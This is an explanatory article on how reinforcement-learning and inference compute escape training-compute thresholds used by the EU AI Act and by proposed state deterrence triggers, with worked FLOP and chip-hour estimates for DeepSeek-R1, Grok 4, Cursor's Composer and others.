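# Reinforcement-learning and inference compute in AI training-compute thresholds

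## What a training-run trigger measures

A training-compute threshold is a fixed amount of calculation, or compute, above which a law or agreement treats an artificial-intelligence (AI) model differently. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a now-defunct US executive order of 2023 set one at 10²⁶. Writers on deterrence between states have considered a similar threshold as a way for a government to judge when a rival's AI project has gone far enough to justify sabotage. Both uses assume that the compute used in training is a good early sign of what a model will be able to do. That assumption took hold when nearly all of the compute went into one long training run. Developers have since added other phases that use compute and make models stronger, so a threshold that covers only the one run may no longer count much of the compute that makes a model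 capable.

### Compute and the phases that use it

Compute is the amount of calculation spent on a task. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication in the number format that computers use for decimals. FLOP count a total, whereas a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100, an AI chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second, which performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP if it runs at that speed for a week.

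A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turn text into a prediction of what comes next. Models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first long training phase, the model goes through a large body of text and predicts each next token. Given "the kettle is on the", it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training software then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token, perhaps "stove", more likely. Trillions of these steps produce a base model, which can continue almost any text but may well follow a question with more questions.

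Post-training is all the further training that a developer does on a base model. In fine-tuning, for instance, the developer trains the model on several thousand conversations in which a question gets a useful reply, and the model starts to reply to questions. Reinforcement learning (RL) is another form of post-training. The developer might give the model a school algebra problem with a known answer and have it generate a hundred attempts, called rollouts. A program scores each rollout, and training changes the model's parameters to make the high-scoring ones more likely. A reasoning model has gone through so much RL that it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers.

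Inference means running a model without changing its parameters, as when somebody asks a chatbot for a soup recipe. The hundred algebra attempts are also inference, but because the model then trains on them, they are called training-time inference. Test-time compute is the compute used for inference once a model is in use, whether by customers or the developer's own staff. The recipe may take a few hundred tokens, while a reasoning model looking for a bug in a program may write tens of thousands before answering. On hard problems, the extra writing tends to improve the answer.

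### Two ways to estimate it

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the two standard estimates of training compute. One starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the approximation C ≈ 6PD, C is compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, explains the factor of six. Running one token through the model, the forward pass, takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters, the backward pass, takes about four more. A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹², or about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The approximation is also close for much larger models. For Meta's Llama 3.1,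 with 405 billion parameters, it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while a detailed calculation that allows for very long texts gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, about 7% more. For designs that activate only some of their parameters for each token, P counts the active ones.

Inference needs only the forward pass, so it uses about two FLOP per parameter per token, a third of what training on the same text requires. A 1,000-token answer from a model of Llama's size takes roughly 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and about 47 billion such answers would equal the compute used to train the model. Inference compute grows large only with many users, many rollouts, or many tokens for each problem.

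The other estimate starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time they run, H their peak speed and U their utilisation, the share of peak speed the job uses. One of the European Commission's examples is a model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and 50% utilisation, that is roughly 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Utilisation in language-model training is usually between 20% and 60%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for earlier steps to finish.

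For the models that Erben and colleagues compared, the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, which matters little for thresholds set in powers of ten. The difference in what they cover matters more. The parameter formula counts only what its user enters, so it omits rollouts if nobody enters their tokens. The hardware formula counts everything the chips did, but it cannot separate pretraining from rollouts or failed experiments. A developer has the records to use either formula, but a foreign government may know roughly how many chips a site holds and how long they have been running without having any idea of P or D.

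### Why the first thresholds counted pretraining

When EU legislators were drafting the AI Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99% of all training compute, according to a 2025 estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and writers from Google DeepMind. Counting only the pretraining run therefore captured nearly all of a model's training compute.

Heim and Koessler, both at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, recommended in 2024 that regulators count only pretraining compute. Scaling laws, measured across many models, show that a model's error in predicting the next token falls fairly smoothly as pretraining compute increases. Nobody had a comparable law for fine-tuning, so adding the two would have lacked an empirical basis. Fine-tuning also usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and the highest share they knew of was 14%, apart from one small robotics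 model. And since many firms may fine-tune the same base model many times, requiring a new measurement after each round would have created too much paperwork for companies and regulators.

Pretraining compute also had practical advantages. A developer can estimate it before the run begins, and a cloud company can confirm it without looking inside the model. At least for a given training method, cutting it to stay under the threshold makes the model worse, which discourages evasion. It also tracks spending. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed, 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million and 10²⁶ about $70 million, so the threshold applied to companies that could afford the obligations.

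All this supports using training compute as a filter, and Heim and Koessler proposed nothing more. They wanted models above the threshold to get a closer look, with capability tests deciding what follows. They knew that training compute might not track capability. They noted that techniques applied after pretraining could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, and that pretraining might one day matter less to a model's final abilities. They expected any such change to be gradual. Heim also co-wrote the 2025 study for the Joint Research Centre, which came after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. In that study, Erben and colleagues admitted that a year earlier they would probably not have foreseen so large a shift of compute into post-training.

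### The idea of a deterrent trigger

If a legal compute threshold catches the wrong model, a company has to do some unnecessary reporting and testing, but a state that uses the same threshold to decide on sabotage can start a conflict by mistake. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, describes a regime of deterrence by sabotage called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that any great power would interfere if a rival were building AI that could overwhelm it, at first covertly, by degrading training runs or making chips fail, then with open cyberattacks, and as a last resort with strikes on data centres. If every power expects this, racing for dominance no longer looks worthwhile. The threat can work only if the state making it can tell when to act. *Refining MAIM*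 (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours deterring advanced AI development altogether, therefore sets three requirements for any red line: a rival cannot take the unwanted step without crossing it, other states can monitor it, and everyone can be told where it is. A trigger in this sense is an observable fact about a rival's project that is meant to set off the response. Whether states can observe such facts in time is disputed, as Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025).

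Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not propose a number of FLOP as the trigger. In their chapter on keeping AI away from terrorists and rogue states, they call compute the most robust tracker of AI capabilities, and they point out that satellites would easily spot a giant state project modelled on the Manhattan Project. They also ask states to learn to tell destabilising projects from data centres that merely serve consumers, a distinction that a chip count does not reveal. They treat what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement, as the most alarming sign. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, still relied on intelligence recursion as the sign when they answered critics. They added that deterrence does not need precise lines fixed in advance, since American generals have threatened a nuclear response to sufficiently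 destructive cyberattacks without specifying how destructive an attack would have to be.

MAIM's red line is a fully automated AI research programme, not one big pretraining run. A fleet of AI researchers at work is inference, so it is not included in a count of training compute. The appeal of a training-compute trigger is that it could go off earlier, since a fully automated research programme is a late moment to react. MIRI wants red lines much further back, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, and a large pretraining run lies somewhere in between. A second MIRI work, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), describes the problem with relying on such runs as a trigger. If dangerous capabilities require large pretraining runs, rivals could sabotage those runs fairly easily. If a little post-training on an existing model is enough, other states may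 get no early warning.

### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, that worry becomes an argument against any trigger defined by a single pretraining run:

1. Reinforcement learning and test-time compute supply a growing part of what the strongest models can do.
2. They use a large amount of compute, or they yield unusually much capability for each operation.
3. A trigger that counts one pretraining run leaves them out.
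4. Developers can spread them over months and over many sites, which also makes them hard to see.

Therefore the trigger misses most of the compute that matters.

Premise 2 joins two claims with an "or", and they have different consequences. Epoch AI and its co-writers made both. They judged that once a strong base model exists, a FLOP of reasoning training adds more capability than another FLOP of pretraining. They also estimated that reasoning-training compute was growing about tenfold every three to five months, against four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. That growth cannot last long, because reasoning training that starts with a tenth of pretraining's compute overtakes it within half a year and then has to compete for the same chips. The 2025 rate alone therefore does not establish how the split between them has settled.

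Premise 3 is true by definition for the narrowest kind of trigger but weaker against others, such as the EU's rule, which already counts some computation beyond pretraining. For test-time compute, the premise holds everywhere. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of existing threshold regimes, found that all of them attach obligations to training compute and none to inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) objects that developers can reach the same performance by trading training compute for inference compute, so a measure that covers only training will understate the performance of some models.

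The same paper supports premise 4 on the grounds that reinforcement learning needs fewer exchanges of parameter updates between machines, so distance between sites is less of an obstacle. Rollouts are also inference, and a data centre producing them may resemble one that serves customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that monitoring tools can still distinguish the two kinds of work by their computational signatures, but warns that the difference may shrink as training and inference converge.

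The conclusion depends on whether "most" refers to operations or to gains in capability. Suppose a developer spends 10²⁵ FLOP on pretraining and, in line with Heim and Koessler's figures, another 1% on post-training that improves the model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in pretraining would. A pretraining trigger misses only about 1% of the operations, but it misses all of the improvement from post-training. The finished model performs like one pretrained with between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If a second developer spends the same 10²⁵ FLOP on pretraining and 9 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the trigger misses 90% of the operations. The gain in capability may or may not be larger than the first developer's, depending on how quickly returns fall. Counting more phases would include the missing operations in the second case, but in the first it would only raise the total from 1.00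 to 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A trigger can also detect a project without counting all of its compute. A state that sets its threshold at 10²⁵ is warned as soon as a rival's pretraining passes 10²⁵, whatever goes uncounted afterwards. Epoch AI and its co-writers expect frontier capabilities to keep appearing where the most compute is spent, so a crude count may still identify the right companies. The omission matters when a project keeps its pretraining under the threshold and makes up the difference later, or when it starts from an existing base model, either its own from the year before or one that another company has released for download. This kind of trigger can go off only once for a model lineage (a base model and all the models later trained from it), however much reinforcement learning follows.

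## How reinforcement learning uses compute, and how much

Premise 2 of the argument is that reinforcement learning either uses a large amount of compute or yields unusually large capability gains per operation. Finding out which applies to a particular model requires counting its operations, and most developers publish too little information for that. In a 2025 review of the first reasoning models, Epoch AI named DeepSeek as the main exception.

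### One training step

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models trained from the same base model. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by reinforcement learning (RL) alone, and then made R1 by alternating fine-tuning and RL. The R1-Zero run is simpler because it repeats a single step 10,400 times.

At each step the software draws 32 questions in mathematics, programming and logic, all with answers that a program can check. The current model writes 16 answers to each question, 512 in all, using up to 32,768 tokens per answer. A program then scores them. For a maths problem it compares the final result with the known one, and for a programming problem it runs the code on test cases. The model also earns points for putting its reasoning and final answer in the assigned places.

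DeepSeek's training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the other answers to the same question. It subtracts the group's average score and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of the scores' spread. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, and the other 12 score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The training software then runs all the answers through the model again and adjusts its parameters to make the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. To keep the model from changing too abruptly, GRPO limits the size of each adjustment and penalises drift from a frozen reference copy, which DeepSeek replaces every 400 steps. The updated model then answers the next 32 questions.

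If all 16 answers to a question get the same score, each ends up at zero and the model learns nothing from them, even though the chips did just as much work. A developer therefore needs a steady supply of problems that the model solves only some of the time. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, a May 2026 post by Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, describes choosing and building harder tasks partway through a run because the model had begun to get most of the existing ones right.

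### Counting the operations

An RL token costs about 2 FLOP per parameter to generate and, like any other token, about 6 to train on. The forward pass happens twice because a model that is only generating does not keep the intermediate results that the backward pass needs. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) adds the two and uses 8 FLOP per parameter for every RL token. For a whole run that gives:

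C ≈ 8 × P × R × T

P is the number of active parameters, R the number of rollouts and T their average length in tokens.

An RL token thus takes only a third more compute than a pretraining token, and the total depends on how many tokens the developer generates. Matching the compute of pretraining on 15 trillion tokens would take about 11 trillion tokens of rollouts, or 2.8 billion answers of 4,000 tokens each. Cursor's rollouts, in which a model works through a codebase, can reach hundreds of thousands of tokens. At 200,000 tokens each, 56 million rollouts would be enough. Longer tasks are one reason RL compute could grow so fast.

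The factor of 8 is somewhat low. GRPO also runs every answer through the frozen reference copy, which adds about 2 FLOP per parameter and token. Long answers also take more compute per token, because generating each new token involves a computation over all the earlier ones, a mechanism called attention. *RSIMed* (2026), a report on medical models, gives the compute for a forward pass over T tokens as 2PT + 2LdT², where L is the number of layers in the model and d is the width of its internal representation. The length at which the second term becomes important depends on the model's design. According to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, attention during generation takes as much compute as everything else once the text reaches about 5,000 tokens for DeepSeek's model, and around 50,000 for Meta's Llama 3 70B. With both corrections, DeepSeek's compute comes to roughly 12 FLOP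 per parameter and token, which is 50% higher but does not change the order of magnitude.

### DeepSeek-R1 in FLOP, chip-hours and dollars

DeepSeek's R1-Zero generated 512 answers at each of 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million answers. Epoch AI read an average length of about 4,000 tokens off a chart in DeepSeek's paper, which gives about 21 billion tokens in total. The model has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion for each token. By the formula, generating the answers took about 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP and training on them took about 4.7 × 10²¹, for a total of about 6.3 × 10²¹.

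DeepSeek pretrained the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took 6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹², or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The RL phase used about 0.2% as many FLOP. The least certain input to this estimate is the average answer length, because DeepSeek doubled the length limit at step 8,200 and answers grew noticeably longer after that. But even with answers twice as long and 12 FLOP per parameter, RL stays below 0.6% of pretraining. RL raised the model's score on a mathematics competition for high-school students from 15.6% to 77.9%.

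The share is larger when measured in chip-hours. In the supplement to the Nature version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), DeepSeek reported that the R1-Zero run took 101,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or 512 chips running for about eight days. Creating the fine-tuning data took another 5,000 hours and training R1 itself took 41,000, for a total of 147,000. Pretraining had taken about 2.66 million chip-hours, so R1-Zero's RL used 3.8% as many as pretraining, and everything done after pretraining used 5.5% as many. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the work after pretraining cost $294,000, compared with about $5.3 million for pretraining.

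The same run is 0.2% of pretraining in FLOP but nearly 4% in chip-hours, about twenty times as much, because it used its chips less fully. An H800 peaks at about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek used for pretraining. Pretraining ran at about 23% of that peak, while this run, with 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP over 101,000 chip-hours, ran at little more than 1%.

Soon after R1's release in January 2025, before DeepSeek published these details, Epoch AI estimated the RL phase at 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about a fifth of pretraining. DeepSeek's first paper did not give the number of questions and answers per step, so Epoch borrowed the settings of an earlier DeepSeek project, 1,024 questions with 64 answers each, and called this the biggest source of uncertainty in its calculation. DeepSeek actually used 32 questions with 16 answers each, which is 128 times fewer answers per step.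 It also ran 10,400 steps, where Epoch had assumed 8,000. Together, these differences make Epoch's estimate about a hundred times too high.

Epoch's estimate of the dollar cost was much closer. It put the cost of turning the base model into R1 at around $1 million, a little over three times what DeepSeek later reported. Epoch had assumed that RL would use the chips about as well as pretraining did, and had dismissed utilisation of around 5% as unrealistic. Actual utilisation was below 5%, so each operation cost about twenty times as much as in pretraining, which cancelled most of the error in the number of operations.

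R1 therefore belongs under the second half of premise 2. Its reinforcement learning added a lot of capability with very few operations, and counting them toward a FLOP threshold would hardly have changed the model's total.

### Why reinforcement learning leaves chips idle

R1-Zero is an extreme case, but RL generally runs at lower utilisation than pretraining. Denain and Wu (2026) assumed utilisation of 15 to 35% for pretraining and 5 to 20% for RL in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, their Epoch AI study of three companies' budgets. The study's appendix gives a lower range for RL, 1 to 10%.

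Much of the loss comes from how models generate text. A chip does arithmetic far faster than it can fetch numbers from memory. In pretraining, it processes thousands of tokens of a text at once, so it can use each parameter it fetches for many operations. When a model generates an answer, it produces one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the active parameters again for each token. Generating many answers in parallel reduces the problem, but chips still spend much of their time waiting for memory. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describe RL work as mostly inference and therefore limited by memory. They give this as a reason why Amazon's Trainium chips, which offer a lot of memory for the money, suit it well.

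Answers also finish at different times. If one answer in a batch runs to 30,000 tokens while the rest stop at 3,000, the chips that finish early may sit idle until the long one is complete. This gets worse when rollouts involve hours of work with software tools. Kourabi and Patel report that many laboratories now update the model while slow rollouts are still running, which can double the number of updates in a given time.

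DeepSeek's system also has to switch between jobs. It loads one set of models to generate answers, another to score and compare them, and then the model to be trained, clearing the chips' memory between phases. To switch less often, DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time, enough for 16 updates. The system runs submitted code and matches answers on ordinary processors, which adds almost no FLOP but takes time, so DeepSeek overlapped this work with the other phases.

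Developers who use separate groups of chips for generating and training have to copy the updated parameters from the training chips to the generating chips after each round. *WeightBridge* (2026), a paper on software for this copying, projects that the time it takes relative to computation will grow about 2.2-fold a year. New models activate a shrinking share of their parameters, so there is more to copy per unit of arithmetic, and chip speeds are rising faster than the speeds of the networks between them.

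The few projects that publish both chip-hours and FLOP fit this pattern. *RSIMed* reports an RL run that used 887 chip-hours on Nvidia B200s and 2.75 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is about 8.6 × 10¹³ FLOP per second per chip, roughly 4% of what a B200 can do in 16-bit arithmetic. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe a much larger project, in which the information company Thomson Reuters continued training an open model from Alibaba's Qwen series. They report 35% and 56% utilisation in RL, against 85% in continued pretraining. These figures are all far above Epoch's, and 85% is more than language-model training normally reaches, so they probably measure something else, such as the share of time the chips were busy. As in Epoch's figures, though, utilisation is lower in RL than in pretraining.

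The ratio of RL to pretraining FLOP equals the ratio of their chip-hours multiplied by the ratio of their utilisation rates. If a developer spends the same number of chip-hours on each, RL performs half as many FLOP as pretraining at the midpoints of Denain and Wu's main utilisation ranges (12.5% for RL and 25% for pretraining). At the extremes of those ranges, RL performs between a seventh as many FLOP as pretraining and a third more. People who estimate compute from outside by multiplying chips by hours and assuming pretraining utilisation will therefore tend to overcount an RL run.

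The compute that a given sum of money buys, like the compute from a given number of chip-hours, depends on the training run. In a January 2025 essay quoted by Epoch AI, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million on RL brought huge gains, and that companies were quickly moving towards hundreds of millions and billions. Epoch estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars would buy more than 10²⁶ FLOP at the cost per FLOP of DeepSeek's pretraining. At the cost per FLOP of R1-Zero's RL, the same money would buy about a twentieth of that.

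### How fast the share grew

The first public sign of rapid growth in RL compute came from OpenAI, whose reasoning model o3 followed o1 by about four months. A chart in the o3 announcement shows o3 with ten times the training compute of o1, but the presenters did not explain what the axis measured. Epoch AI concluded that it almost certainly shows RL compute alone. An early version of o1 appears on the chart with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scores about 25% on a hard maths test, which a model with so little total training could hardly do. The absolute amounts and the unit are not public. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), Epoch AI judged that RL was still a small fraction of total training cost at the time of o1 and o3.

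Epoch based its estimate of tenfold growth every three to five months on that step. Its 2025 forecast was that RL, at this pace, would catch up with the largest training runs of any kind, then somewhat above 10²⁶ FLOP, perhaps within a year. For the starting point, Epoch looked to the few models with known figures:

- DeepSeek-R1, at the early estimate of 6 × 10²³ FLOP.
- Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, whose RL stage took 140,000 hours on H100 chips. Epoch turned this into about 10²³ FLOP by assuming 30% utilisation, a pretraining figure. That is under 1% of the pretraining of the Llama model it started from.
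- Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, with under 10²⁰ FLOP, less than 0.01% of pretraining.

Epoch thought that R1 was the best guide to o1, since the two scored about the same. If compute grows tenfold every three to five months, it takes seven to eleven months to rise from 6 × 10²³ to 10²⁶, a factor of about 170. Starting from the 6 × 10²¹ that DeepSeek's published settings imply, it takes 13 to 21 months. OpenAI may well have used far more compute on o1 than DeepSeek did on R1, so the correction does not refute the forecast, but it removes the best public evidence for a starting point as high as 6 × 10²³.

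xAI announced that it had caught up only months later. In xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), published in July, the company stated that it had used its cluster of 200,000 chips to run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale", with more than ten times as much compute as before. The comparison varies from one account to the next. The technology news site The Information reported ten times the RL compute of Grok 3, while the magazine R&D World had xAI's co-founder Jimmy Ba claiming ten times that of any rival model. xAI gave no FLOP and no chip-hours. It also credited new software with making its training six times as compute-efficient, which leaves open whether "ten times" refers to the chips it used or to the work they did.

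The size of Grok 4's RL phase relative to pretraining depends on whether compute is measured in chip-hours or FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training the model took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, but warns that this rests on vague statements by xAI. If "pretraining scale" meant equal chip-hours, RL took about 123 million H100-hours, or about 26 days on the whole cluster. That would be between 2 × 10²⁵ and 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 5 to 20% utilisation, while pretraining would come to between 7 × 10²⁵ and 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 15 to 35%.

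Cursor went further, starting from existing models. Its Composer 1.5, from February 2026, scaled RL twenty times beyond its predecessor on the same pretrained model, according to Plushcap's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, a summary of Cursor's announcement. *Cursor Composer 1.5* (2026), a guide by the marketing agency Digital Applied, adds that post-training took more compute than pretraining the base model. Composer 2.5 is built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* cites a launch graphic in which Cursor's additional training makes up about 85% of the total compute, which would be nearly six times what Moonshot AI used. The 85% is an upper limit for RL's share, because Cursor also continued pretraining Kimi K2.5 before RL began.

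Other large developers were far below this level. Kourabi and Patel estimated in January 2026 that Alibaba's post-training compute for its Qwen models was around 5% of its pretraining compute, and that Google's was probably under 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro at launch. Google then raised the amount for Gemini 3, though they considered it still small compared with other laboratories'. These are analysts' estimates, and Kourabi and Patel do not specify a unit either.

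| Model | Compute after pretraining, relative to pretraining | Phase counted | Unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | under 0.01% | RL | FLOP | Epoch AI |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | under 1% | RL | FLOP | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, early estimate | about 20% | RL | FLOP | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from published settings | about 0.2% | RL | FLOP | calculated from *DeepSeek-R1* |
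| DeepSeek-R1, including R1-Zero | 5.5% | all post-training | chip-hours, dollars | calculated from DeepSeek's Nature supplement |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | under 5% | all post-training | not stated | Kourabi and Patel |
| Qwen models, early 2026 | about 5% | all post-training | not stated | Kourabi and Patel |
| Grok 4 | about 100% | RL | not stated | xAI |
| Composer 1.5 | over 100% | all post-training | not stated | Digital Applied |
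| Composer 2.5 | nearly 600% | all further training | not stated | Creeta |

The high figures for reinforcement learning's share of compute all come from companies describing their own products, or from others repeating those companies' claims, and none specifies a unit. Every figure based on a count that someone can check is low.

### Whether the forecast came true

If xAI's account of Grok 4 is right and compute is measured in chip-hours, Epoch's forecast came true for at least one company, sooner than Epoch expected. Measured in FLOP, Grok 4's RL phase probably fell a little short of the largest runs of the time. Cursor used more compute to further train Composer than Moonshot AI had used to train the base model. This is a different threshold from Epoch's, since RL can take up a large share of one model's compute and still use far less than the largest runs. The forecast had not come true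 for Google or Alibaba by the start of 2026.

Technical reports from the second half of 2026 add some detail, mostly about smaller projects. Chen and colleagues put the training of their Thomson models at 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP under the EU's counting method. The larger model started from a Qwen model with 17 billion active parameters. If Alibaba pretrained that model on 36 trillion tokens, as it did the previous generation, pretraining took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and all the training Thomson Reuters added, including RL, used about an eighth as much.

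*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) examines how much of a fixed budget a developer should devote to RL. In experiments with very small models, the best share of compute for RL rose from about 20% at 50 million parameters to about 28% at 680 million. The exact split made little difference near the optimum, but the upward trend held. Frontier models are more than a thousand times larger, so the result supports a growing share but does not show where it levels off.

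A published training-compute total may leave out RL. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small open model, compares the training compute of several models in one chart. The figure for its own model covers pretraining, fine-tuning and training on another model's outputs, but excludes reinforcement learning. The figures for the other models vary in which phases they include.

A high RL share may also be temporary. It rises while a developer keeps training the same base model and falls when the developer pretrains a new one. Cursor announced in May 2026 that it and SpaceX's AI division were training a much larger model from scratch, using ten times as much total compute. If RL compute grows less than tenfold, its share will fall below 85%, even if the number of operations spent on RL rises.

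## What reinforcement learning and longer thinking add to capability

A phase that takes few operations still satisfies premise 2 if each operation adds an unusually large amount of capability. The usual evidence comes from the early reasoning models. Epoch AI and its collaborators compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model set to think for a long time before answering. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1-high scored 77%. On MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in a collection of competition mathematics, GPT-4o scored 50% and o1-high scored 95%. Their best guess was that OpenAI had built o1 on GPT-4o, with RL that took less than a tenth as much compute as pretraining. They judged that using the same compute for more pretraining would hardly have changed the scores.

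DeepSeek's R1-Zero is better documented. Epoch AI and its co-writers cite a rise from 10% to 71% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, after 8,000 steps of RL. DeepSeek reports a similar gain of about 60 points for the full run. Because the RL used roughly 0.2% of pretraining compute, rather than the 20% that Epoch AI had assumed, the gain per operation was about a hundred times larger than Epoch AI and its co-writers thought.

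These results are now dated. The strongest models of late 2026 get nearly everything right on tests of this kind, and much smaller models have caught up with the early reasoning models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best models with 13 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single AI chip, now reach about 94% on MATH Level 5, roughly o1-high's score.

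Both comparisons also combine the effects of two changes. RL altered the models' parameters, and the altered models then wrote much longer answers. A developer pays for RL once but for longer answers every time someone uses the model. Existing thresholds count at most the compute used for RL, so how much of the capability gain they miss depends on how much comes from each change.

### Ord's comparison of the two

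The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), separated them with charts that OpenAI had published. The September 2024 announcement of o1 includes a pair, both with accuracy on AIME problems on the vertical axis. One plots it against RL compute and the other against test-time compute. The horizontal axes are logarithmic, so equal distances stand for equal multiples, and each spans a factor of 100. In both charts the points lie close to a straight line:

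score = a + b × log₁₀ C

C is the compute, and b is the number of percentage points gained for every tenfold increase. A 100-fold increase in test-time compute raises accuracy from about 20% to about 80%, so b is about 30. The same increase in RL compute raises it from about 33% to about 66%, so b is roughly half that. Halving b doubles the orders of magnitude needed for the same gain, so going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times as much test-time compute, or 100² (10,000) times as much RL compute. Calculating directly from the rounded end points gives a factor of about 4,000 instead, a difference well within the error of reading values off a chart.

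A chart from the launch of o3 extends the RL line. Accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude of RL compute, again about 15 points for each tenfold increase. Ord's rule also implies that ten times as much RL raises scores about as much as using three times as many tokens. OpenAI gave o3 about ten times o1's RL compute, and o3 does match o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 matches o3 with a third of the tokens on GPQA Diamond and a programming test. That supports the rule only if GPT-5 had ten times o3's RL compute, and OpenAI has not disclosed how much it had.

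Ord concludes that RL mostly teaches models to use longer reasoning. He compares Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, which reasons before it answers, with Sonnet 3.6, the model Anthropic probably derived it from. When both write short answers, Sonnet 3.7 is only a little better at AIME problems. But it can make good use of about 30 times as many tokens, and most of its lead comes from the extra tokens.

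Longer answers may also explain part of the RL line's shallow slope. If the average answer lengthens in proportion to the number of training steps, compute grows with the square of the steps, so a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps.

Ord then compares RL with pretraining. Two older estimates suggest that 1,000 times as much test-time compute improves capability about as much as 100 times as much training compute. RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as test-time compute for the same gain, so matching a 100-fold increase in pretraining, roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next, would take about 1,000,000 times as much RL. One order of magnitude of pretraining is therefore equivalent to about three of RL.

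If a developer's RL uses 0.1% as much compute as its pretraining, increasing the RL a thousandfold would make the two equal, double the total, and improve the model about as much as ten times the pretraining would. Another thousandfold increase would bring the same improvement again but multiply the total by about 500. In November 2025, Ord expected one or two more jumps from RL before further gains required large increases in total compute. His report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), treats Grok 4 as inconclusive support for this pattern, because xAI used roughly 10²⁶ FLOP after pretraining without a clear leap in performance.

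Based on these figures, the two halves of premise 2 tend to hold at different times. A small RL phase adds a lot of capability per operation but barely raises the total compute count. Once the phase is as large as pretraining, including it raises the count sharply, but each further operation adds little capability.

### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI responded in February 2026 that the charts Ord used have few points, that OpenAI left the numbers off the axes, and that slopes of this kind often depend on details outsiders cannot see. The objection about the axes is the weakest because Ord's method needs only ratios, and he found a later version of the o1 charts in which OpenAI printed the relative values.

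The objection about algorithms is stronger. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient when it was a small part of the cost, and developers have since found better methods and built better tasks. Epoch AI pointed to a 2025 experiment in which a newer recipe improved more than twice as fast per tenfold increase in compute as GRPO, DeepSeek's algorithm. Doubling the slope of Ord's RL line would close the gap with test-time compute and reduce his factor of 10,000 to 100. The experiment shows how much the slope can vary, but it used far less compute than o1 or o3, so it doesn't establish the slope for the largest models.

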